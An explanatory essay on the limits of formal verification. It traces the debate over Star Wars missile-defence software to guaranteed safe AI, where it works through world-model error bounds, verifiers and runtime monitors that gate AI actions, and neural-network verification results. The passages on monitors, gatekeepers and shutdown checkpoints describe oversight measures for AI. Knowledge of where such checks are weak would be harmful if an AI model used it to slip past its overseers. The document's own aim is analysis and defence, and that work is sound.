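*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that accompanied Parnas's resignation letter. His case against the missile shield begins with the assumptions that any weapon-aiming program makes about its targets. These assumptions determine how the program recognises a target, how often it reads its sensors and what it discards as noise. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys as late as the day of battle, and the old assumptions could then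 cause fatal errors. Parnas also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, in which case programmers would have no expert whose methods they could copy.

The enemy would also attack the shield itself, so nobody could know which of its computers, sensors and communication links would still be working. In Parnas's experience, a system could tolerate failed parts only under certain conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear war: engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

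No one could rehearse a missile war, either. When programmers make even a minor change to the software in a military aircraft, crews test it on the ground and then in flights that closely imitate combat. Faults still turn up in battle, and programmers repair them on the spot. The navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. He thought software becomes reliable only through such repairs, and a missile war would be over before programmers could make any.

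Better methods would not make up for the missing experience. Since 1977 Parnas had been rebuilding a navy program with the best techniques academics could offer. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going. He had learned from it that good design depends on having built similar systems before, and nobody had built anything like the shield. He wrote that he could not do the job even with all the resources he wanted.

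Behind these reasons was a more general one, which explains why tests of some cases reveal so little about others. Suppose a beam sags by at most one millimetre for each extra tonne, and engineers have measured the sag at 0, 10, 20 tonnes and so on. Any load in between is within 5 tonnes of one they tested, so its sag is within 5 millimetres of a measured value. More generally, suppose a function f satisfies

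|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y| for all x and y

and the tests are a distance d apart. Then no value between two tests can differ from the nearest measured value by more than L × d / 2. Engineers can rely on this kind of continuity as long as they keep the beam within its normal operating range. Software usually has no useful L, as the overflow on the 32-bit machine showed. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

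### Why a proof would not have rescued the shield

Parnas devoted an essay to formal verification and rejected it as a remedy, even though a proof covers cases that tests miss. Some of his objections concerned the state of the art, since the proved programs he had seen were all well under 500 lines and did neat mathematical tasks. He also thought, like De Millo and colleagues, that people cannot trust a long proof that only its author has read. Proof assistants, and AI systems that write proofs for them, have since weakened both objections.

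Parnas's other objections do not depend on how well anyone can write or check a proof. Nobody had a specification for the shield, and any specification would face the 1979 doubt about whether it matched what people meant. The proof would also have to hold after the enemy had destroyed some of the equipment. In 20 years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he found its assumptions extremely unrealistic. He could not imagine a convincing proof of even a small part of the shield's software, and added, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it".

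### The moon over Greenland

Smith prepared *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. He said people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved all the programs in the new weapons systems correct. Ladkin calls this conclusion drastic and explains the reasoning behind it. Designers first model the problem they want to solve and then write a program in the terms of that model. A proof compares the program with a specification written in the same terms, so it cannot show whether the model fits the world.

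Smith added that every model leaves things out, because a description that included everything would be too unwieldy to use. But the program acts on the world itself, including the parts the model omits.

His example was a false alarm, which *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* also describes. On 5 October 1960 the North American air defence command received a top-priority warning from its radar station at Thule, Greenland, that missiles were heading for the United States. The Canadian air marshal in command had the warning checked, and after 15 to 20 minutes it proved false. The radar had apparently picked up echoes from the moon.

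Would a correctness proof have prevented this? A simplified radar, with invented figures, shows what it depends on. The radar sends out a pulse every 0.04 seconds. When an echo arrives t seconds after the latest pulse, the program calculates

distance = 300,000 × t / 2 kilometres

because radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second and have to go out and back. The formula is right for anything closer than 6,000 kilometres, whose echo returns before the next pulse leaves. Now suppose the moon rises, 387,000 kilometres away. Its echo takes 2.58 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses, the last of them 0.02 seconds ago. So t is 0.02, and the program reports an object 3,000 kilometres away.

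If the specification only repeats the formula, the proof succeeds. If it requires the reported distance to be the true one, the proof fails until somebody adds the premise that every echo comes from within 6,000 kilometres. As with overflow, people have to write the assumption down to complete the proof, but they still need their own knowledge of the sky to notice that it is false.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later revived Smith's argument. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that nearly all accidents involving software result from unsafe requirements.

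### The case for a looser design

The panel that Parnas had left included Richard Lipton, who had co-written the 1979 attack on program proofs. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that technology that could be developed within several years would be enough for the shield's software.

The group agreed with Parnas that such large software would contain errors, and it expected no breakthrough that would eliminate them. It recommended proof only for a few critical parts, such as the code that releases weapons, and thought it more important to keep those parts simple. But unlike Parnas, it believed that a different design could make the software manageable.

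The contractors' designs relied on close coordination of every sensor and weapon, which the group thought would require software too complicated to build or test. It instead proposed small battle groups that could act on their own. In its preliminary simulations, weapon platforms that chose their own targets in the first minutes needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. In return, the software would be simpler, and an error in one battle group would not spread to the others.

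Engineers could also test each group separately and infer how the whole shield would perform. The Eastport Study Group compared this with the way planners judge nuclear missiles, which nobody can test all at once. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they assume a similar proportion in war. Suppose that 1,000 missiles each succeed with probability 0.8, independently of one another. The expected number of successes is 800, and the standard deviation is

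√(1000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 13

so the actual number will almost certainly be close to 800.

The inference fails if one cause can defeat every group at once. If there is a one in ten chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools them all, there is a one in ten chance that the shield will fail almost completely. Engineers could test every group for years without discovering this weakness unless they thought of that decoy. The Eastport Study Group wanted different companies to build the parts. This would reduce shared programming mistakes but not shared ignorance about the enemy. The group conceded that countermeasures were hard to predict, and wanted teams of specialists to invent attacks for use in simulations.

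The Eastport Study Group also held the shield to a lower standard than Parnas did. Parnas judged the project by Reagan's aim of ending the threat of nuclear missiles. The group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. A guarantee for this purpose could allow a much higher probability that a given warhead gets through than a guarantee for Reagan's aim could.

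The argument continued in newspapers, at a software engineering conference in London and in the RISKS Forum (1985), an electronic newsletter about the dangers of computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, some people thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped idea too hastily, when the panel was meant to explore problems and try to solve them. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which supported the shield, argued that decentralising it would break the software problem into smaller, more manageable ones.

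John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, defended the project's feasibility more directly. He wrote in *Computing for SDI* that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs (McCarthy, 1985). In a letter of 31 July, he accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to support a political cause (McCarthy, 1985). He added in notes from that autumn that newspapers had reported far fewer software failures than hardware failures, for example in the space shuttle programme, though he called this only an impression (McCarthy, 1985).

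Parnas's main objection was that nobody knew what should be proved. McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out the proof, but his remark about verification does not address that objection. The shuttle is also a poor comparison, because its engineers could learn from every flight and no enemy was trying to make it fail.

### The Office of Technology Assessment's verdict

Congress asked its own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether the software was feasible. The study's advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport Study Group. The agency's report, *SDI* (1988), found a "significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically in its first, and presumably last, real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, a threshold it called arbitrary. It explained that "significant"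 meant large enough to take seriously, but did not put a number on the probability.

Its evidence came mostly from earlier systems. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after extensive use and modification. Engineers working on Safeguard, an earlier missile defence, tested it against one or two missiles at a time. During tests of the prototype, they realised they had prepared it for the wrong set of faults. They corrected this within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 per cent of the code, because they had designed the software with such changes in mind. Engineers would have no such time to correct mistakes in the full shield before having to depend on it.

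Testers can sometimes try a random sample of possible situations to estimate the probability that a serious flaw remains. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that they must know which situations are possible, including the enemy's countermeasures. Officials in charge of the shield replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the United States had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without complete tests. Nobody built the full shield, so the question was never settled in war.

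### An AI system in an open setting

Suppose a national health service wants an AI agent to buy medicines for all its hospitals. The agent would forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers and place orders without human approval. Its developer offers a proof that the probability of a dangerous shortage is at most ε under a world model m.

Unlike the shield's designers, the health service can expand the agent's role gradually. It can first let the agent buy stationery for one hospital, with a spending limit and a person who approves each order. If that goes well, it can add bandages, then common drugs, then more hospitals. By the time the agent buys cancer drugs, it will have dealt with thousands of real suppliers, and staff will have corrected many mistakes in m. The telephone network became dependable in the same way. Parnas's claim that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the shield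 therefore does not extend to most uses of AI. Developers can also start with uses that need almost no world model, such as translating programs from C to Rust.

But each stage changes the agent's surroundings. A seller of fake cancer drugs has far more to gain from deceiving the agent than a stationery supplier does, so years of honest stationery deals are weak evidence of what will happen later. Once the agent buys for the whole country, its orders will also move prices and may cause the shortages it predicts. Nobody can stage a real pandemic to test the agent. The lack of a full rehearsal therefore still matters for the largest uses and the rarest events. It matters most for an agent that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, because nobody can test its proposals on a smaller climate first.

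The agent faces opponents who adapt, as the shield would have. Soviet engineers could not have tried out their decoys on a working shield before a war, but a dishonest supplier can try one trick after another on the agent and keep whatever works. The health service can learn from the failed attempts, though, whereas the shield's operators would have had no second battle in which to use what they learned.

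The Eastport Study Group's remedy is harder to apply to AI. If every hospital runs its own copy of the same agent, the copies do not fail independently, because a message that fools one will probably fool them all. The health service could buy agents from several developers, but the developers may have trained them on much the same data.

The time available to correct a mistake depends on the task. A medicine order takes days to arrive, so staff can usually cancel a bad one. An agent that defends a computer network may have to act within seconds, so people will learn of its mistakes only afterwards. Developers can sometimes create time by adding a delay before any action that people cannot undo. In 1960, people stood between the radar's warning and any response, and the delay this created gave them time to check.

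The purchasing agent's greatest advantage over the shield is that it can often decline to act. When it is unsure, it can pass the order to a person, whereas a shield that held its fire for the same reason would let the warheads land. Guaranteed safe AI can use this option by having a verifier check each proposed action and block any that it cannot show to be within the bound. Declining is not always safe, though, because a hospital that waits too long for insulin will run out.

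A verifier will also block an action only if it is unsafe under the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that check for signs that the model is wrong, but an unfamiliar situation can produce the same readings as a familiar one. In the simplified radar, the moon and a missile 3,000 kilometres away both give t = 0.02, so a monitor that received only t could not tell them apart. It would need another source of evidence, such as a second radar that sends its pulses at a different rate, or a person outside who could see the moon rising.

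## How errors in a world model weaken a safety guarantee

The developer of the medicine-buying agent offered a proof that the probability of a dangerous shortage is at most ε under a world model m. No model of suppliers, hospitals and diseases will be exactly right, so the health service needs to know how far the true probability could exceed ε if m is slightly wrong. A short formula gives the worst case, but one of its inputs is very hard to obtain.

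### How people would build the model

The scale on which Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models runs from 0, the weakest, to 5.

| Level | World model | Where its assumptions are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Hidden in the AI system's training data and design |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | Inside the simulator, where nobody can read them |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | Inside that system, though people can test how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature |
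| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | In a text that the experts have read |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | In the laws, and in data about how things stand at the start |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | There are none about the world |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that never rules out anything the detailed laws allow. Level 5 suits requirements that do not depend on the surroundings, such as the requirement that a program never print a stored password.

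Engineers have written adequate models by hand for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars, in settings they know well or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI system that deals directly with people, economies or ecosystems, so machines would have to do much of the modelling. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, ordinary code that includes random choices. Experts could then read the program, but making its predictions accurate would be hard.

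Machines can also learn a model from data, but many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Bayesian induction avoids this in theory. It keeps many candidate theories and weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. When their predictions differ for an unfamiliar case, the combined prediction is uncertain. The exact calculation is usually far too slow, so researchers are trying to approximate it with neural networks and random sampling. Even the exact calculation helps only if one of the candidate theories is roughly right.

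### A bound that includes the model's error

Suppose the agent takes some action in some situation. The model gives probabilities Q for what happens next, while reality follows probabilities P, which nobody knows. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event:

d(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If the chance of a late delivery is 2 per cent in the model and 5 per cent in reality, the distance is at least 0.03. Assume that the distance is at most δ in every situation and for every action, and that "what happens next" includes everything the agent observes. The effect on the guarantee over T steps follows from comparing two runs.

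1. Start one run in the real world and one in the model, from the same state, with the same policy choosing the actions.
2. While the two runs have the same history, the policy acts identically in both. P and Q agree on all but at most δ of their probability, so we can pair their outcomes in such a way that the runs separate at the next step with probability at most δ.
3. Over T steps, the probability that the runs separate at some point is at most Tδ.
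4. If harm occurs in the real run, then either it also occurs in the model run, which has probability at most ε, or the runs have separated.

Therefore

real probability of harm ≤ ε + Tδ

Suppose ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1,000. The developer has proved that the probability of harm in the model is at most one in a million, and the model's error at each step is at most one in ten thousand. The bound on the probability of real harm is then 10⁻⁶ + 1,000 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in ten. A better proof would barely lower this bound, because the model's error contributes 0.1 even if ε = 0. To bring the bound down to two in a million with the same ε, the error at each step would have to be at most 10⁻⁹.

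Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar bound in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, the policy will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. With the same figures, this is about 0.905, so the chance of failure is at most about 9.5 per cent.

Both formulas give upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower, because some errors, such as getting the colour of delivery lorries wrong, don't affect anyone's insulin. But the worst case is possible. If each order has a one in 10,000 chance of involving a kind of fraud that the model omits, and every such fraud causes a dangerous shortage, then 1,000 orders carry a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one shortage. Someone who knows only δ cannot tell which sort of error the model makes.

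Total variation distance can also be large when a model's prediction of a physical quantity is only slightly wrong. If the model predicts that a refrigerator will be at exactly 5.0 °C and it is at 5.1 °C, the predicted and true distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless. A modeller therefore has to predict a range of temperatures.

### Errors in situations nobody has seen

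The health service could try to estimate δ from its records. Suppose the model leaves out an event that has a probability of 10⁻⁴ in a certain situation. Staff would need to see that situation about 30,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of observing the event at least once. They might see that many routine orders for paracetamol.

The records contain no observations of a situation that has never come up, so any value of P for it is consistent with them. Staff can argue that the new situation resembles familiar ones, but that argument is itself part of the model, and Parnas pointed out that small changes in software can have large effects. The bound also requires the largest error across every situation the agent might reach, while ordinary accuracy tests report an average. A model that is perfect in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and completely wrong in the last has an average error of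 10⁻⁴, but if the agent's policy keeps returning to that last situation, the error at each of those steps is 1.

Deploying an AI system changes which situations occur. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so records from the early years would no longer describe how people drive. They expect powerful AI in particular to create unprecedented situations. So δ will usually be a judgement rather than a measurement, however precise ε is.

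### Wider models, shorter runs and monitors

Instead of trying to make one model more accurate, developers can ask the verifier to consider many. The safety of a braking car shows what this costs. A car travelling at v metres per second that slows by a metres per second every second needs a stopping distance of

v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop if a = 8, as on a good dry road, and 50 metres if a = 4, as on a wet one. If the world model allows every value from 4 to 8, the verifier will require a gap of 50 metres. The guarantee then holds for any road within that range, and nobody has to estimate how often it rains. On ice, with a = 1, the car needs 200 metres and the guarantee no longer holds. The modellers could add ice to the range, but the car would then have to keep a gap of 200 metres even on dry roads.

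They could shrink the gap again if they knew how often roads freeze, since the specification might tolerate a small enough risk. Without good records, their uncertainty is Knightian, and they have to plan for the worst plausible frequency.

With a set of models, δ becomes the distance from reality to the nearest model in the set. If reality lies inside the set at every step, δ is zero and the real probability of harm is at most ε, however long the run. This is the benefit of a cautious model. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the verifier to check every one. This could work for pedestrians, because nobody can run faster than about 13 metres a second, but it works badly for a chatbot's readers. If the model allows a reader to do anything after a reply, any reply might lead to harm, and the verifier will block them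 all.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She suggests using the approach for AI systems that might be unsafe to deal with directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The question is fair, since psychology has no obvious counterpart to the pedestrian's top speed.

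A shorter run reduces T, the other factor in Tδ. With T = 10, the error term falls from 0.1 to 0.001, but 100 such runs in a row bring the total back to 0.1 unless errors are corrected between runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the system shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of each period unless a verifier clears it to continue. The purchasing agent could then restart from a count of the boxes on the shelves, and staff could correct m before a second error compounded the first.

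Monitors can also detect errors in the world model while the system is running. The safety guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor checks for evidence that it is wrong. Another comment on Ammann's post called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be true of an unconditional guarantee.

A monitor helps more when evidence of an error in the model arrives before the harm. A car can measure the air temperature and detect wheel slip long before it needs to brake hard, so it can keep a gap of 50 metres in summer and 200 on ice. Rare events give less warning. If the model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million per step and the real chance is one in 10,000, the disaster may be the first sign of the mistake. The system also needs something safe to do when the monitor detects a problem. Nobody can simply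 switch off the controller of a moving car, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and follows a smaller set of safety rules.

### Dickson's four objections to the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that world models good enough for strong guarantees will not arrive in time. The first four of his five challenges to guaranteed safe AI are about modelling, and the fifth is about matching a proof to a physical machine.

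Dickson began with Smith's old point, that proofs are about symbols and not the world, and illustrated it with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that flaws in the lander's code would not make it fail, but the tool gave no assurance about the landing. Dickson noted that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cited an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk in place. He expected AI developers to get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods, as the Tδ term also suggests.

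Next he argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, using DNA synthesis as his example. He thought a verifier would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

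Even a perfect simulator would need data on the initial state of what it simulates. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require about a million times as much data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the laws of physics are not enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations, allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Dickson complained that this appears only in a footnote, although gathering the data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

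In his fourth challenge, he questioned whether AI would do this work. He agreed that AI was likely to help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would transform modelling or data collection. Human experts have spent millions of hours on these problems, and adding machines of the same ability might not be enough to solve them. If only a superintelligent AI can build the world models, they will come too late to protect people from the AI systems built before it.

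### What the replies answer

Omohundro replied that he wanted a biosafety board to approve DNA sequences and the synthesiser to refuse any without the board's digital signature. The proof would cover only the refusal. He said nobody had proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. Another commenter also accused Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make, because the 2024 paper describes synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

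This answers Dickson's objection for the narrow property. The world model only has to cover the machine's circuits and signature scheme. The board judges the biology, and the proof does not cover its mistakes. But the DNA-screening system in the 2024 paper would have to judge the risk of any given sequence, so Dickson's objection applies to it.

Dickson had suggested that the paper depends on a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that it does not, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. This corrects Dickson about ε, but Dickson's main argument was about δ, which a larger ε does not reduce.

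Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete account of everyday phenomena and that engineers in every field have reliable models based on it. A commenter replied that engineers use different approximations for each application and rely heavily on measurements, and that nobody has derived how water freezes from fundamental theory alone. Both could be right, because the laws may be complete even if nobody can finish the calculations needed to apply them in some cases.

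His better point was that proofs do not always need simulations. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with no friction, Newton's law gives ma = −kx, where x is the distance from rest and a the acceleration. The energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero. So ½kx² can never exceed E, and the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long anyone waits. The proof covers all future time without predicting where the weight will be at any moment. If someone could find a similar limit for an epidemic or a power grid, Dickson's demand for years of simulation would lose its force there. Another commenter doubted that such neat simplifications exist for complex systems built from neural networks.

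The choice of model can also determine whether a safety proof succeeds. Omohundro had mentioned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is impossibly hard at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, because the diagram leaves out power source failures. Omohundro answered that engineers cannot prevent physical failures but can put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage. Those bounds would have to come from records of how often real generators fail.

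Omohundro largely agreed with the fourth challenge and called it the biggest. He hoped that AI would soon prove theorems and translate engineering textbooks into formal models. The Fermat proof of 2026 supports the first hope, which Dickson had not disputed. It provides little evidence about the second, because its mathematics did not have to match anything in the physical world.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such a system is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. But a guarantee needs a model that is good enough for everything the system might do, while a dangerous system only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan, which it can adjust as it goes. The accurate models might also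 arrive at the same time as the dangerous systems, as Dickson feared.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, made the same complaint in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and favours using many methods, but said of the three-part GS AI scheme that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would have to show that a world model matches the world instead of showing that an AI system is safe. He thought proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

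Moving a problem into the world model is worthwhile if the problem is easier to examine there. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. An expert on medicine supplies can read a Level 3 model and spot a missing kind of fraud, but cannot do this with a neural network. This advantage disappears at Level 1, where the world model is a second black box.

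Threat modelling also relies on assumptions, but it does not usually produce a figure like 10⁻⁶, which people may mistake for the chance of harm in the real world. A developer who publishes ε should therefore also publish T, an estimate of δ, and the reasons for believing that estimate. Those reasons would closely resemble the threat model that Hatfield-Dodds asks for.

### Where models have worked, and what ARIA now funds

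Imperfect models can support very reliable engineering. According to figures Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent a decade. Engineers have also proved guarantees for the collision and safe-region rules they write for robots and drones. These proofs cover a few physical quantities with well-tested equations, not the whole product. Dickson pointed out that no self-driving car comes with a guarantee that it will not crash.

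The largest attempt to extend such methods to AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the tools the agency wanted in 2025 as a common language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and for checking proofs.

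The programme has since changed course. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, so ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised models. ARIA now lists that part of the programme, which was meant to build a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, as cancelled.

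In May 2026 Ammann, now the programme's director, published a revised plan. *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million was moved from training AI models to building tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to let many AI agents produce formal models and proofs, and to help people audit them. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The planned tools would therefore search for hidden assumptions, represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and check whether new observations fit the model.

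Much of this has yet to be achieved. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools, and the work runs until the end of 2027. ARIA reports that one team is working with industrial partners on AI that could cut costs and deliver more medicines on time, a problem close to the health service's. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

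The first applications will be in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was about which security-critical systems people could verify with current methods, and Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. He chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly. A firewall can also do its job with a world model that assumes very little. The model can let the network deliver any sequence of bits, so no attacker can send something the model leaves out. However, if a model let medicine suppliers do anything, the purchasing agent would be unable to place an order.

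## Proving properties of learned systems

A firewall follows rules that people wrote. The agent that buys medicines would probably be a neural network, so its policy π would be a long list of numbers produced by training. The guarantee ψ(π, m) ≤ ε depends on π as well as the world model m, so even if m were perfect, somebody would still have to prove a property of those numbers.

### What a program has and a network lacks

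Hoare's program for dividing x by y repeatedly subtracts y from the remainder r and adds 1 to the quotient q each time. Its proof depends on one fact, x = r + y × q. This is true at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and stays true after every pass because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. Intermediate assertions like this one let verifiers divide a long proof into short steps. The programmer can usually supply them, because they are the programmer's reasons for writing the program that way. Larger programs also have parts with stated purposes, so verifiers can prove a sorting routine correct once and rely on it wherever it appears.

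A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers known as weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common is

ReLU(z) = z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. Nobody decides what a particular neuron is for or what should be true halfway through the calculation. The developers know how they trained the network but usually not why it works, so a verifier has only the network's arithmetic to reason from.

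### Continuity

De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that programs lack continuity, and Parnas said the same of the missile shield's software. A network built from sums, multiplication by fixed weights and ReLU is continuous, because none of these operations has jumps, so networks seem to escape this objection. Such a network also satisfies the inequality for the sagging beam, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|, but L can be enormous. If each layer can double a difference, 20 layers can multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million.

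Small changes to many inputs also add up. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the smallest possible change to one of them is 1/255 of the full range. Suppose a network's score for the label "cat" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If someone moves every number by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, it rises by

3,072 × 0.1 / 255 ≈ 1.2

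A person would see no difference, but the score for "cat" could now exceed that of a label that had been ahead by 1. Although the scores change continuously, the chosen label changes abruptly when one score passes another.

### Proving a bound on a small network

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The simplest way to bound y is to work out an interval for each neuron. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This is correct but too cautious, because it ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same x and cannot both be large. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer:

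1. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
2. If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check.

The best tools avoid most of the splitting by bounding each neuron with a line instead of a single number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. So

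y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, which proves the exact bound without splitting into cases. But the line is at ½ when z = 0, while ReLU is at 0, and such gaps can build up over many layers. A tool then uses branch and bound, which splits one neuron into two cases, recalculates the bounds, and splits further only where they are still too loose.

### What the tools managed in 2026

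Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

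| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Class stays the same when the wording changes | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
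| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small changes to the image | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives changes to the image | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The aircraft networks have 300 neurons each, and three tools settled every problem about them in less than two minutes per problem. The tools therefore did not have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, but probably no tool can avoid such growth on every network. One benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks, so that some input produces a specified output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that was fast on every network would also be fast on all these puzzles, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Another benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute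 the same function but are harder to verify.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The benchmark's transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but the winner settled only 61.5 per cent of their problems. They contain more kinds of non-linear calculation than the other networks, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though training for more robustness makes them less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly, and the winner could prove that for 66 per cent of them the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57 and 35 per cent.

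The verification tools are themselves programs that have not been proved correct. One tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would rarely be caught. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties, while Vibecheck, which came second, received none, although an AI had written it in two months under its developers' direction. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them, so, as in the earlier controversy over program verification, a proof may not hold for the program as the machine runs it.

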